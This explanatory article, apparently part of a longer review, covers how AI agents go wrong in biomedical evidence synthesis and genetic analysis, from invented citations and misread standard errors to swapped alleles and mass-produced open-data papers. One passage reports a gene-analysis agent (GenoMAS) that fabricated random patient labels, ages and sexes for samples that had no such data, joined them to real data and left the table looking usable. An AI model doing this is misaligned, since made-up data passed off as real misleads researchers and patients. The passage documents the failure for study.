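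Journals retract papers when the results prove unreliable, whether through fraud or honest error. An agent that works from a saved copy of a paper may miss the retraction notice. Retracted trials do end up in meta-analyses that guideline writers then rely on. A fairly simple remedy is to check every included study against a current list of retractions and to repeat the check whenever someone reuses the result. Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, an essay by Cochrane's editor-in-chief, criticizes AI tools in general but says that AI manages retracted papers well.

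### Invented and mismatched citations

An agent writing up what it has read may cite papers that do not exist. According to Wong and colleagues, Keplinger and colleagues asked five deep research tools to write a dermatology literature review. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's Deep Research led to an identifiable paper, and about 70% were correct in every detail. Google's and Perplexity's tools did much worse, with invented authors or titles in 47% to 50% of their references. These were 2025 products, and newer ones probably invent fewer references.

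Invented references are fairly easy to catch, because a program can look up every title in a database. It is much harder to notice when a real paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it, because a reader who follows the link finds a paper on the right subject and may stop checking there. In the same test, more than half of the cited statements from OpenAI's tool contained an inaccuracy or misrepresentation of the source, even though this tool had the most accurate references.

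Wong and colleagues had a better result when they tried OpenAI's tool themselves. In under eight minutes, it produced a table of biomarkers that might predict who responds to immunotherapy. They checked all of the table's content and citations against the original publications and found no errors, though one table is weak evidence of how often the tool gets everything right.

### Extracting the right number

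The paper that reports the 8 mmHg fall probably contains dozens of similar figures, such as the fall in the placebo group, after six weeks instead of twelve, or among patients over 65. If an agent copies one of these by mistake, the table will contain a real number from the right paper, but for the wrong group or time point.

Researchers at Arizona State University and the Mayo Clinic developed EviSearch, which tries to prevent extraction errors with detailed definitions and repeated reading. It fills in 133 columns for each paper on trials in one type of advanced prostate cancer. Each column's written definition specifies the statistic, patient group, trial arm, time point and unit. One agent receives the entire paper, including page images, while a second works only from the text of pages it retrieves by searching. A third extracts the values itself before receiving the first two agents'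 answers, then decides on a final value. A separate verifier works out its own answer from the cited page before comparing it with the proposed one.

EviSearch scored 91.70% without human help when its output was compared with correct answers prepared by clinicians. Every value had a page reference and a supporting quotation, and the verifier's reading matched 98.9% of them. Some of the errors were values that EviSearch failed to find and so could not cite. Others were wrong despite having a citation, so a link to the source makes a value easier to check but does not guarantee that it is correct.

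The system is most useful for choosing which cells a person should review. It sends a reviewer those on which the first two agents disagree and those whose values the verifier could not reproduce, which together made up 15.6% of the table. Correcting every error in these cells would raise accuracy to 95.22%, compared with 93.00% if the reviewer checked the same number of cells at random.

For a single paper, this means checking about 21 of the 133 cells, about six of which contain an error. Roughly eight more errors remain in the unchecked cells, many of them values that both agents missed. If the reviewer also checked every cell that both agents had left blank, accuracy would reach 98.04%, but the share of the table to check would rise to 63.4%.

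The idea of using disagreement this way comes from *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* (Khan, Ayub and colleagues, 2025), which showed that agreement between two language models helps to separate accurate extractions from inaccurate ones. (A living review is one that researchers keep updating as new trials appear.) In the EviSearch results, however, the cells in the review queue contained only 40% of the errors. Most errors were in cells where the agents had agreed, and models can agree because they share a mistake.

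Ahuja and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which EviSearch rejected any value that the verifier could not reproduce. However, 53% of the rejected values were correct, and the verifier had failed to find them. The full system was also slightly less accurate than the second agent alone, which scored 92.27%. All these results come from one disease area, and a language model, Claude Opus 5, graded the answers.

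Cao and colleagues report similar accuracy for otto-SR, which extracted 93.1% of 4,495 data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for human researchers. The data came from 495 studies in seven reviews, so the test was broader than EviSearch's.

### Reading a drug company's archive

Drug companies hold a great deal of unpublished evidence, much of it about drugs they abandoned. Zheng, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *From Archives to Decisions*, tested an agent system called DiscoVerse on part of Roche's archive. The documents covered 180 molecules and more than four decades, with about 10,000 pages per molecule. The researchers asked seven factual questions about each molecule, such as what the first dose in humans was, and Roche's scientists checked the answers against the original documents.

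Precision, the share of DiscoVerse's positive answers that were correct, ranged from 71% for the effective dose to 91% for the treatment regimen. Specificity, a measure of how well it recognised when information was absent, ranged from 67% to 88%. Recall, meant to show how much of the available information a system finds, was at least 98.6% on every question.

DiscoVerse's high recall means that it nearly always gave an answer when there was one to find, but the answer could still be wrong. If the documents contained the first human dose and DiscoVerse gave a different one, the graders counted a false positive, which lowers precision but not recall. The scoring rules for that question did not include missed answers, so recall had to be 100%.

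Most of the errors came from confusing one context with another. DiscoVerse gave 100 mg/kg as the first human dose of one drug, but it was monkeys that had received that dose. It said that healthy volunteers had received 0.75 mg/kg of another drug, but that dose was only planned and no human had taken the drug yet. When asked for the highest dose in a repeated-dose trial, it gave 40 mg, which came from a single-dose trial. Zheng and colleagues describe such errors as failures of contextual understanding rather than hallucinations, although their examples include a side effect that was not in the source.

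Such mistakes could seriously distort an analysis of what makes drugs succeed. If an agent records a planned trial as a completed one, it adds human evidence that does not exist. Zheng and colleagues did not score DiscoVerse's answers about why Roche had abandoned each drug, because the real reasons were often not written down, some documents were missing and the original project leaders had left. An agent with only a registry entry is unlikely to establish the reason if Roche's own scientists cannot do so from the company's archive.

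### How one misread number can take over a pooled result

A meta-analysis gives more weight to trials with more precise results. In the usual method, inverse-variance pooling, the weight of each trial is one divided by the square of its standard error:

$w_i = \dfrac{1}{SE_i^2}, \qquad \text{pooled effect} = \dfrac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad SE_{pooled} = \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i}}$

The standard error (SE) measures how uncertain a trial's average is. It is easy to confuse with the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much patients differ. For a trial with $n$ patients, $SE = SD/\sqrt{n}$, so with 100 patients the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. Papers often print one or the other after a ± sign, and it is not always clear which.

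Suppose five trials each measured the fall in blood pressure in 100 patients, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. Each trial has a standard error of 1 mmHg and a weight of 1. Four of the trials found an average fall of 2 mmHg, and the fifth found 8 mmHg. The pooled result is 3.2 mmHg, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 4.1.

The fifth paper gives its result as "8 ± 1", where the 1 is the standard error, but the agent records it as the standard deviation. The software divides it by ten to get a standard error of 0.1, so the trial's weight becomes 1/0.01, or 100, which is 96% of the total weight. The pooled result jumps to 7.8 mmHg, far from the correct answer, and its confidence interval of 7.6 to 8.0 makes it look much more certain.

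Some meta-analyses use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials and so weights the trials more equally. With a common version of that model, the same mistake produces a pooled result of 3.3 mmHg, close to the correct 3.2. The confidence interval is much wider, however, so the error looks like ordinary variation between trials.

A simple plausibility check would catch this mistake. A standard deviation of 1 would mean that nearly every patient's blood pressure fell by between 6 and 10 mmHg. Patients' responses to drugs vary more than that, and the other trials all had standard deviations of 10. The reverse mistake, recording a standard deviation as a standard error, would give this trial a hundredth of its proper weight. This is harder to notice because the trial would barely affect the pooled result, which would stay close to the results of the other trials.

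### How wrong outcome labels change a comparison

Agents also extract categories, such as whether a trial succeeded, which is what the Virtual Biotech's agents did. If the true success rate is $p$, the rate in the agent's table will be:

$p_{observed} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - p) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$

Sensitivity is now the share of successful trials that the agent labels as successes, and specificity is the share of failed trials that it labels as failures.

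Suppose drugs against one group of targets succeed 30% of the time and drugs against another group 20% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. The agent has 90% sensitivity and specificity in both groups. It labels 34% of trials in the first group as successes (27% correctly and 7% wrongly) and 26% in the second (18% correctly and 8% wrongly), so the measured ratio falls to 1.31. When the error rates are the same in both groups, mislabelling does not create a false difference, but it makes a real one look smaller, and a researcher might miss it.

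Labelling errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose both groups have a true success rate of 20%, and the agent recognises every success but also labels some failures as successes: 10% of them in the first group and 3% in the second. The observed success rates are then 28% and 22.4%, a ratio of 1.25, although the true rates are equal. Because 92% of the labels are correct in the first group and 97.6% in the second, a developer could truthfully report accuracy above 90% for both.

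Error rates could differ like this for ordinary reasons. One group may contain more cancer drugs, whose early trials often have no comparison group and no clear definition of success. Or its results may come more often from company announcements, which tend to describe failures favorably. A larger dataset would make the false ratio look more precise without correcting it.

If the error rates are known, researchers can work backwards to the true success rate:

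$p = \dfrac{p_{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$

In the first example, this turns 34% back into 30%. But researchers need to estimate the error rates separately for each group they compare, so people have to label a random sample from each.

### The attempt to reproduce Cochrane reviews

Errors in each step can accumulate or cancel out, so it is useful to test the whole process. Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of a full issue of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. In at least half of the reviews, otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews, since otto-SR was also updating them. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant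 result and one lost one.

In the first version of the abstract for *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues reported that otto-SR finished the 12 reviews in two days, a task that would take people about 12 work-years. They concluded that language models could conduct reviews autonomously "with superhuman performance". The revised abstract omits the two-day figure and the claim of superhuman performance. It adds that two people checked every discrepancy and that the new meta-analyses used the checked data, so the three changed conclusions came from otto-SR and human reviewers together.

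Outsiders have had little chance to test the system. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, notes that its developers had not released it publicly as of 2026. The librarian who compiled the page had spoken to the developers but could not assess the tool without access. According to Knowledgespeak, a news site for the publishing industry, Cochrane has pointed out that many evaluations of such tools have methodological limitations and often rely on studies by the tools' own developers.

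Cochrane's editor-in-chief writes in the Nature essay that, with the tools Cochrane has tried, both the software and its users need long periods of training. So far, each review has taken longer with the tools than without them.

### The RAISE guidance

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence agreed that reviewers may use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Reviewers remain responsible for the result and must disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as which studies to include or what data to extract. Flemyng and colleagues ask them to report the tool's name, version and date of use, the evidence that it suits their review, and any financial interest they have in it.

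The position builds on the RAISE recommendations (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), which the organisations update as the tools change. The March 2026 guidance sorts uses of AI into five categories: acceptable, acceptable after human verification, acceptable after validation within the review, exploratory only, and not acceptable. The part of the list that Cochrane has published allows agents that plan and run their own searches to explore the literature at an early stage, but they "should not be used as part of any formal evidence retrieval". RAISE applies to evidence syntheses, not to every study of drug targets, but a study whose agents find their own trials would not meet this standard.

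Thomas and Hair, who co-wrote RAISE, distinguished verification from validation in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* at a meeting of the US National Academies in April 2026. Verification means checking that an AI tool's outputs are correct, as reviewers should do when a language model drafts text. Validation means testing whether the tool performs well enough for the review in question. Using AI for screening, extraction or quality assessment requires validation, so a good score on someone else's benchmark is not enough.

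Thomas and Hair acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what level of performance is acceptable. An overall accuracy threshold would be a poor standard because errors differ so much in their consequences. A misspelt trial name may do no harm, but in the blood pressure example, a single misread standard error more than doubled the pooled result.

Cochrane is now running its own study of AI tools in real reviews. It chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and expects results in the latter part of 2026. The study should provide some of the independent evidence that is missing for otto-SR. Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it* reports that a Cochrane journal invited Nested Knowledge's developers to describe their AutoLit tool, published the paper, and retracted it a few months later over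 conflicts of interest, even though the developers had disclosed their equity in the company.

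## Errors in handling and interpreting genetic data

GWAS results come as tables, so an agent can load them directly. Interpreting the numbers still depends on conventions, such as which version of the human genome the positions refer to, and many files do not state them. If an agent assumes the wrong convention, the table still has the right columns and valid values, and no error message appears. In *Agentic genomics*, Corpas, Guio and Fatumo (2026) consider the most dangerous errors that agents make with genetic data to be silent failures like this one, in which a faulty analysis returns a plausible result.

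### One variant at two positions

Geneticists give a variant's location as a chromosome and a position along a reference genome, which is a standard human DNA sequence. Two versions are in wide use, GRCh37 from 2009 and GRCh38 from 2013. GRCh38 added and corrected stretches of sequence, which changed the numbering of most positions.

The variant rs429358, in the gene APOE, helps determine whether someone carries ε4, the form of the gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Its position on chromosome 19 is 45,411,941 in the GRCh37 version of the reference genome and 44,908,684 in GRCh38, a difference of about half a million DNA letters. If an agent looks up the GRCh37 position in a database that uses GRCh38, it will find a location near ERCC1, a gene involved in DNA repair. The agent might then wrongly attribute a well-known genetic association with Alzheimer's to DNA repair.

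Corpas and colleagues warn that an agent can mix versions of the reference genome when it chains together tools with different defaults, but they have no figures on how often this happens. A format check will not catch the error, because both numbers are valid positions on chromosome 19. It is better to compare the DNA letters in the variant file, which normally gives the reference genome's letter at each position, with those in the version being used. If the version is wrong, about three-quarters of the rows will disagree, because there are four possible letters. A single row may agree by chance, so the check is much more reliable on a whole table.

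### Effects assigned to the wrong allele

A GWAS table reports the effect of one version (allele) of a variant, the effect allele, compared with the other. Suppose a variant has alleles A and G, and each copy of A multiplies the odds of a disease by 1.20. If G is the effect allele instead, the same result is an odds ratio of 1/1.20, or 0.83. Either figure is correct if the table correctly labels the effect allele, but a column named "A1" contains the effect allele in some files and the other allele in others.

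If an agent attaches the 1.20 to G, an allele that protects against the disease appears to cause it. The p-value stays the same, so the result looks just as convincing. If A makes a protein more active, the swap could lead researchers to choose a drug that boosts the protein instead of one that blocks it. Swapped alleles can also reverse the result of Mendelian randomization, a method that uses genetic variants to test for causes.

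Swapping alleles can hide an effect as well as reverse it. If two equally precise studies both find an odds ratio of 1.20 and the agent swaps the alleles in one of them, the pooled odds ratio is exactly 1.00, which means no effect.

Comparing allele frequencies between studies often reveals swapped allele labels. If the effect allele has a frequency of 30% in one study and 70% in another study of a similar population, someone has probably mixed up the labels. This comparison does not help when both alleles have a frequency of about 50%.

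Laboratories may report the same genetic variant from opposite strands of DNA. A on one strand pairs with T on the other, and C pairs with G, so one laboratory may report A/G and another T/C. Software can convert between the two, but an A/T variant has the same two letters on both strands, so the letters alone do not show which strand a laboratory used.

A program that looks for only one letter can misread even the easy cases. The variant rs9923231, near the gene VKORC1, affects how sensitive people are to the blood thinner warfarin. The high-sensitivity allele is A on one DNA strand and T on the other. A program that searches for A in a file that records the allele as T will miss it and may report normal sensitivity. ClawBio, an open-source library of genetic analyses for agents, includes a correction for this variant.

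### Missing data read as normal

Many variant files list only the places where a person's DNA differs from the reference genome. If a position is absent, either the person matches the reference there or the test did not cover it. A program that treats every absent position as normal will therefore give the most reassuring results to people whose tests covered the fewest positions.

ClawBio packages each analysis as a "skill", a set of code and written instructions that an agent can find and run. One skill reads the file from a consumer genetic test, checks 12 genes and gives dosing advice for 51 drugs. A few weeks after ClawBio's release in early 2026, a computational biologist audited its library of skills and gave this one an empty file. The skill returned an "all-normal" report with recommended dosages for all 51 drugs.

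Such a report could seriously harm a patient who relied on it. According to ClawBio's project page, about 0.5% of people carry variants in the gene DPYD that can make the standard dose of the cancer drug fluorouracil lethal. Manuel Corpas, who created ClawBio, was already demonstrating a way to photograph a medicine's package and get advice that takes the user's genome into account. When he described it in March 2026 on the Bioinformatics CRO Podcast's *Episode 82 with Manuel Corpas*, he also said that none of ClawBio's skills was mature.

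ClawBio's community disclosed the failure publicly and changed the skill so that it stops with an error if it cannot recognise the file. On 2 June 2026, Corpas and colleagues tested it with an empty file, a file of non-genetic content and a file that contained only comments. The skill stopped with an explicit error each time and still produced a full report from a valid file. Corpas maintains ClawBio, so this was not an independent test, but the code is open, so others can easily repeat the test.

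The three faulty files contained no genetic data. A file with hundreds of thousands of valid rows but none for DPYD is harder to handle. Its format is correct, so the program has to detect that one gene is missing and withhold advice on fluorouracil. ClawBio's photograph feature has an "insufficient data" category for such cases, but the June test included no such file.

Biostochastics' *ClawBio Skill Correctness Bench* (2026), an outside test, covers only ten of ClawBio's 84 skills. It lists a pass rate of 92.3% on 182 tests, which leaves 14 failures. The skills have clearly improved since the original audit, when they passed 80 of 140 tests, but the two pass rates are not directly comparable because the number of tests changed.

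An agent may also replace missing data with invented data. *GenoMAS* (2025) describes an agent system for analysing gene activity that had to separate patients with atherosclerosis from healthy people in a public dataset. The only sample description it could read was "pool of human cell line RNA". The agent wrote code that labelled 40% of the samples as patients at random and gave every sample a random age and sex, instead of reporting that the diagnosis was unavailable. It then joined these invented values to the real gene-activity data.

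A later check counted the samples in each group. A 40/60 split is reasonable, so the table passed and the system saved it as usable, even though any association in it would be noise. The agent wrote in its notes that it had generated synthetic data "for testing purposes only". A person who read the notes would have found the problem, but a program that loaded only the table would have missed it.

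### Ancestry mismatch

A polygenic score combines the small effects of many variants into one estimate of a person's genetic tendency towards a disease or trait:

$\text{score} = \sum_j \beta_j g_j$

Here $g_j$ is the number of copies of effect allele $j$ the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and $\beta_j$ is that allele's effect as estimated in a GWAS. The score therefore depends on who took part in the GWAS. Ancestry mismatch means applying a genetic result to people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied.

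Corpas and colleagues argue that an agent with no instructions about ancestry will usually choose a score from people of European ancestry. They did not test this, but there are clear reasons to expect it. Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities*, estimated that 79% of GWAS participants were of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population. European scores are therefore the most numerous, and they tend to come from the largest studies and have the most citations. They also tend to have the highest published accuracy, because researchers usually measured it in other Europeans. An agent that selected scores by any of these criteria would probably choose a European one.

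Martin and colleagues applied genetic scores from European studies to 17 traits in UK Biobank, a British research database of half a million people. Compared with people of European ancestry, accuracy was about 37% lower in people of South Asian ancestry, 50% lower in people of East Asian ancestry and 78% lower in people of African ancestry. A score that explained 10% of the variation in a trait among people of European ancestry would explain about 2% among people of African ancestry.

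Much of this loss of accuracy occurs because the variants in a score are often only inherited alongside the ones that affect the disease. Which variants people inherit together differs between populations, so a variant that predicts disease in one population may predict it poorly in another. European studies also miss variants that are common only in other populations. Average scores can differ between populations for reasons unrelated to disease risk, so a cut-off that marks the top 5% of Europeans as high-risk may mark a much larger or smaller share of another group.

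Current agents tend to finish an analysis without warning that the genetic score they used hasn't been validated in the population being studied. Corpas and colleagues want each score to carry a record of the populations in which researchers validated it, so that an agent can refuse to use it for others. This only works if the agent can identify a person's population. In one ClawBio demonstration with 736 Peruvian samples, Amazonian groups such as the Matzes and Awajún did not resemble any population in the reference panel, but a program that simply chose the nearest population would still have matched them to one.

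### How geneticists classify a variant

Ancestry also affects decisions about single variants. A variant that is common in one African population may look rare in a mostly European database, and so seem more likely to cause disease than it is.

Laboratories usually classify genetic variants using criteria that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published in 2015. The five classes are pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. A variant is of uncertain significance when there is too little evidence or the evidence conflicts.

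Each type of evidence has a code that shows whether it suggests a variant is pathogenic or benign, and how strong it normally is. PS3, for example, means that well-established laboratory experiments show damage to the gene's function, which is strong evidence that the variant is pathogenic. BS3 is the benign counterpart, used when such experiments show no damage. PP4 means that a patient's symptoms or family history closely fit a disease with a single genetic cause, which is only supporting evidence that the variant is pathogenic. Expert panels at ClinGen, a resource funded by the US National Institutes of Health, adapt the codes to particular genes and diseases.

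The original rules combine codes by counting them. In 2018, Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the rules closely fit a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior probability and updates it with each item of evidence:

$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times O_1 \times O_2 \times \dots$

Each $O$ is the strength of one item, expressed as odds. With a prior probability of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and one item of evidence for pathogenicity changes the probability as follows:

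| Strength of evidence | Odds | Probability after one item |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 19% |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 32% |
| Strong | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 350 | 97% |

A variant needs a probability of at least 90% to be likely pathogenic and more than 99% to be pathogenic.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

Multiplying the odds assumes that the items of evidence are independent. One supporting item multiplies the odds by 2.08, which raises the probability from 10% to 19%. If an agent finds that item in three places and counts it each time, it multiplies the odds by about 9 and raises the probability to 50%.

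At 50%, the variant would still be of uncertain significance, but the same mistake can change its class if there is other evidence. With one strong and one supporting item of evidence, the probability is 81%, which is still uncertain. If the agent counts the supporting item three times, the probability rises to 95% and the variant is classified as likely pathogenic, even though there is no new evidence.

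One observation about a variant can reach an agent through several sources. For example, a laboratory may cite a paper on a single patient when it submits the variant to ClinVar as likely pathogenic. A prediction program trained on ClinVar's classifications may then give the variant a high score. An agent could mistake the paper, the ClinVar entry and the score for three independent pieces of evidence.

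Prediction programs also overlap with each other. One popular program, REVEL, combines the scores of 13 other tools, so agreement between REVEL and one of those tools adds very little evidence. The 2015 criteria count computational predictions only once because of this overlap. The criteria also included a code for another laboratory's classification without its underlying evidence, but ClinGen recommended in 2018 that laboratories stop using it.

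The tools that connect agents to databases can hide overlap between pieces of evidence. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a large collection of scientific tools for agents. The audit included CIViC, a database of cancer variants. CIViC contains evidence items, which come from individual studies, and assertions, which summarise several items. Its programming interface can make the two hard to tell apart, so an agent may count an assertion as new evidence in addition to the items it summarises.

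The audit also found that ToolUniverse's search of ClinGen's gene records does not accept a variant's position in the genome. An agent with only a position might search for the gene instead and find strong evidence that the gene can cause a disease. Many such genes have mostly harmless variants, so the evidence would be little help in judging whether this variant is harmful.

### CGBench

To classify a variant, an agent has to read a paper, decide which code its evidence fits and judge how strong that evidence is. Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) tested eight language models on these skills in *CGBENCH*, using the decisions of ClinGen's expert curators as the correct answers. They gave the models the full text of each paper and the relevant instructions, but not the figures or supplementary files.

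One task, with 205 test cases, was to choose the right code for a paper about a given variant and disease. The models were fairly good at judging the overall direction of the evidence, and GPT-4o correctly identified it as pathogenic or benign in 86% of its answers. They were much worse at choosing the exact code. The most precise model, o4-mini, was right 42% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Showing the models up to 30 worked examples raised the best score to 48%.

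In the second task, the models received a code and had to decide whether the paper met its requirements. The curators had accepted 43% of the 242 codes, but most models accepted around two-thirds. GPT-4o, which had the best overall score, accepted 80% of the codes that the curators had accepted but also 56% of those they had rejected, so nearly half of the codes it accepted were wrong. In a real classification, each of those mistakes would multiply the odds by an unwarranted factor.

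A third task was to extract experimental evidence that a gene causes a disease. The curators recorded an average of 1.3 items per paper, while the four models in this test recorded between 2.3 and 3.4. GPT-4o had the highest precision, but only 49% of the types of evidence it listed matched the curators'. The curators could also raise, lower or keep each item's default strength score, and the best model made the same choice in 45% of cases.

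Models could assign the correct code without giving a correct reason for it. For the codes that the models had got right, Queen and colleagues used another language model to compare the models' explanations with the curators'. GPT-4o's explanations agreed with the curators' 49% of the time without worked examples and 70% of the time with 30 examples. These percentages are rough because the language model that made the comparisons was imperfect.

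In one experiment, Queen and colleagues gave the models only the paper's identification number instead of the paper itself. GPT-4o still got the direction right about as often as before, and o4-mini's precision on direction rose from 74% to 88%. Even with the number of a random, unrelated paper, o4-mini's precision was 85%. Precision on the exact code fell, from 42% to 24% for o4-mini with the correct number.

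Queen and colleagues think the models may have learned the variants' classifications during training, and so could give the direction without using evidence from the paper. This is another form of double counting. If an agent has already retrieved a variant's ClinVar classification, the model's interpretation of a paper may match it only because the model learned the same classification in training.

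### AcmGENTIC

AcmGENTIC searches for laboratory experiments on a single variant and drafts a report for a curator. In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, Saadat and Fellay (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini, on the main steps. They used variants to which ClinGen's curators had applied PS3 or BS3, the two codes for laboratory experiments.

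The models first screened 1,058 abstracts for experiments on variants. They found 90% and 89% of the relevant abstracts, but rejected only 59% and 65% of the others. This balance is reasonable for a first screen, since a curator can easily discard irrelevant papers.

The next step was to find the right variant in the full paper. This was difficult because the same variant may appear under an rs number, a position in either genome version, a change in the DNA or a change in the protein, and older papers often use their own shorthand. AcmGENTIC gives the models a list of these names, but they still failed to match the variant in 26% and 30% of 466 variant–paper pairs, all of which curators had linked. AcmGENTIC makes no decision in such cases, which is much safer than assigning one variant's experiment to another.

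When o4-mini found the variant and reached a decision, it was right about the direction of the evidence 96% of the time. But the published figures imply that about 90% of these cases were damaging variants, so a program that always answered "damaging" would have scored about 90%. The harmless variants are a better test, and the figures imply that o4-mini recognised 24 of 29, while gpt-4o-mini recognised only 13 of 35. Counting failed matches and undecided cases, o4-mini gave a correct direction for about 61% of all pairs.

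Both models chose the correct strength of evidence, out of four levels, only 34% to 36% of the time. A paper can state in one sentence that a variant damages a protein, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the researchers validated the experiment, and those details are often in figures or supplementary files. Mistakes about strength have large consequences, because a strong item of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor nine times as large as a supporting item does.

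Saadat and Fellay therefore want curators to check every proposed strength. They also built a slower mode in which an agent examines the figures and tables separately, but did not measure whether it was more accurate. Newer models would probably do better on their tests and on CGBench, since the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would still have trouble with evidence missing from the files they receive.

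*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) presents a newer agent, ClinGeX, whose instructions address some of these problems. They tell the model to distinguish between observed facts, official rules, tool results, sources' claims and its own conclusions, and to consider conflicting and missing evidence before answering. This should make double counting easier to spot, because a curator can see when three claims come from one observation. ClinGeX still relies on the model to follow detailed instructions about evidence, which the models in CGBench did poorly.

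## False patterns from running many analyses

An agent can read every paper and genetic table correctly and still report a false pattern, because large datasets contain patterns that arise by chance. Human researchers face the same problem, but the work each analysis took used to limit how many they tried. An agent can try dozens in an hour, and with enough tries, one will usually give a small p-value by chance.

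### The probability that a significant result is true

The probability that a significant result is true depends on the prior π (the share of tested ideas that are true), the test's power (the probability of a significant result if the effect is real) and the threshold α (the probability of a significant result if there is no effect):

$P(\text{true} \mid \text{significant}) = \dfrac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1 - \pi) \times \alpha}$

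Suppose an agent tests 1,000 genes for a link with a disease, and 10 of them have one, so the prior probability of a link is 1%. With 80% power, it finds 8 of the 10. With a significance threshold of 5%, it also gets significant results for about 50 of the 990 genes that have no link. Of the roughly 58 significant results, 8 are true, or about 14%. If half the genes had a link, about 94% of the significant results would be true at the same power and threshold.

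*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this kind of calculation famous. Its simulations suggested that a research claim is more likely to be false than true in most study designs and settings. That conclusion depends on prior probabilities that nobody can measure directly. It is much less controversial that a hypothesis tested in an agent's search of a whole genome has a lower prior probability than a researcher's hypothesis about one gene that earlier experiments pointed to.

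Now suppose the agent analyses each gene in twelve ways and reports the version with the smallest p-value. It might vary the age limits, the definition of the disease or the factors it adjusts for. If the versions were independent, the chance of at least one false positive for a gene with no link would be:

$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{12} = 0.46$

Among the 1,000 genes, the agent would now report about 455 false links along with nearly all of the 10 real ones, so the probability that a reported link is real would fall to about 2%.

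Real versions of an analysis overlap because they use mostly the same people and measurements. Leaving out everyone over 80, for example, may barely change the p-value. If all twelve versions always gave the same answer, trying them all would leave the chance of a false positive at 5% and the probability that the finding is true at 14%. With partial overlap, the chance of a false positive lies between 5% and 46%, and the probability that the finding is true lies between 2% and 14%.

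Unpublished failures have the same effect if twelve laboratories each run one analysis and only those with a significant result publish.

### Formulaic papers from open health data

NHANES, a US government health survey, combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download the data. Its latest round has over 700 variables, which form about 245,000 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, testing every pair at the 5% threshold would give about 12,000 significant results.

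In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a health condition. Journals published an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Many of the papers used only some of the available survey years without a clear reason. Fourteen of them studied the same measure of inflammation, and ten of those left out usable data. Two linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although NHANES had the data for 1999 to 2020. A researcher can have a good reason to choose certain years, but trying several ranges is also an easy way to get a smaller p-value.

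Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills, companies that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications, are using AI to produce such papers. Their counts fit that explanation but cannot prove it. The number of papers had already jumped in 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Free software that downloads and analyses NHANES data probably contributed too.

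The pattern extends beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers based on 36 health and biomedical data sources. Papers from nine of these sources, including UK Biobank, the Finnish genetic study FinnGen and the US database of reported drug side effects, showed signs of mass production. The number of papers using these nine tripled from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than the earlier trend predicted. Papers on genomics in general, the comparison group, grew only 1.4-fold. The count includes good papers as well as bad ones, so the excess doesn't measure how many findings are false.

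A similar problem occurs in Mendelian randomization, which uses genetic variants to test for causes. Researchers can now do a basic study in minutes with public GWAS tables and free software. Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden (2025), in *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One*, report just over 6,500 such studies in 2024, with the number almost doubling each year since 2022. *PLOS One* alone received nearly 1,800 such submissions in 2024. *Frontiers in Endocrinology* received 552 in 2023, up from four in 2020, according to *The proliferation of derivative and redundant studies in endocrinology* (2024).

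Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025), in *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, looked through about a hundred recent papers and judged most to be low quality. They also reported that annual users of OpenGWAS, a platform that automates Mendelian randomization studies, rose from about 20,000 in 2020 to 150,000 in 2025, and that searches per user rose sharply. They think some users may be p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant). More searches could also reflect larger legitimate projects, but the increase is a reason to ask authors how many pairs of traits they tried.

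Journals have responded with stricter submission requirements. The *European Journal of Epidemiology* sends Mendelian randomization papers to reviewers only if they include a completed reporting checklist. The *Journal of Global Health* asks authors who use open data to explain five aspects of their analysis. However, *Beyond "Epidemiological Alchemy" in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* (2026) points out that AI can write those explanations too. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, lists warning signs for people compiling systematic reviews, such as formulaic titles, implausibly large effects, no preregistration and no correction for false discoveries.

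### Experiments with agents on the same data

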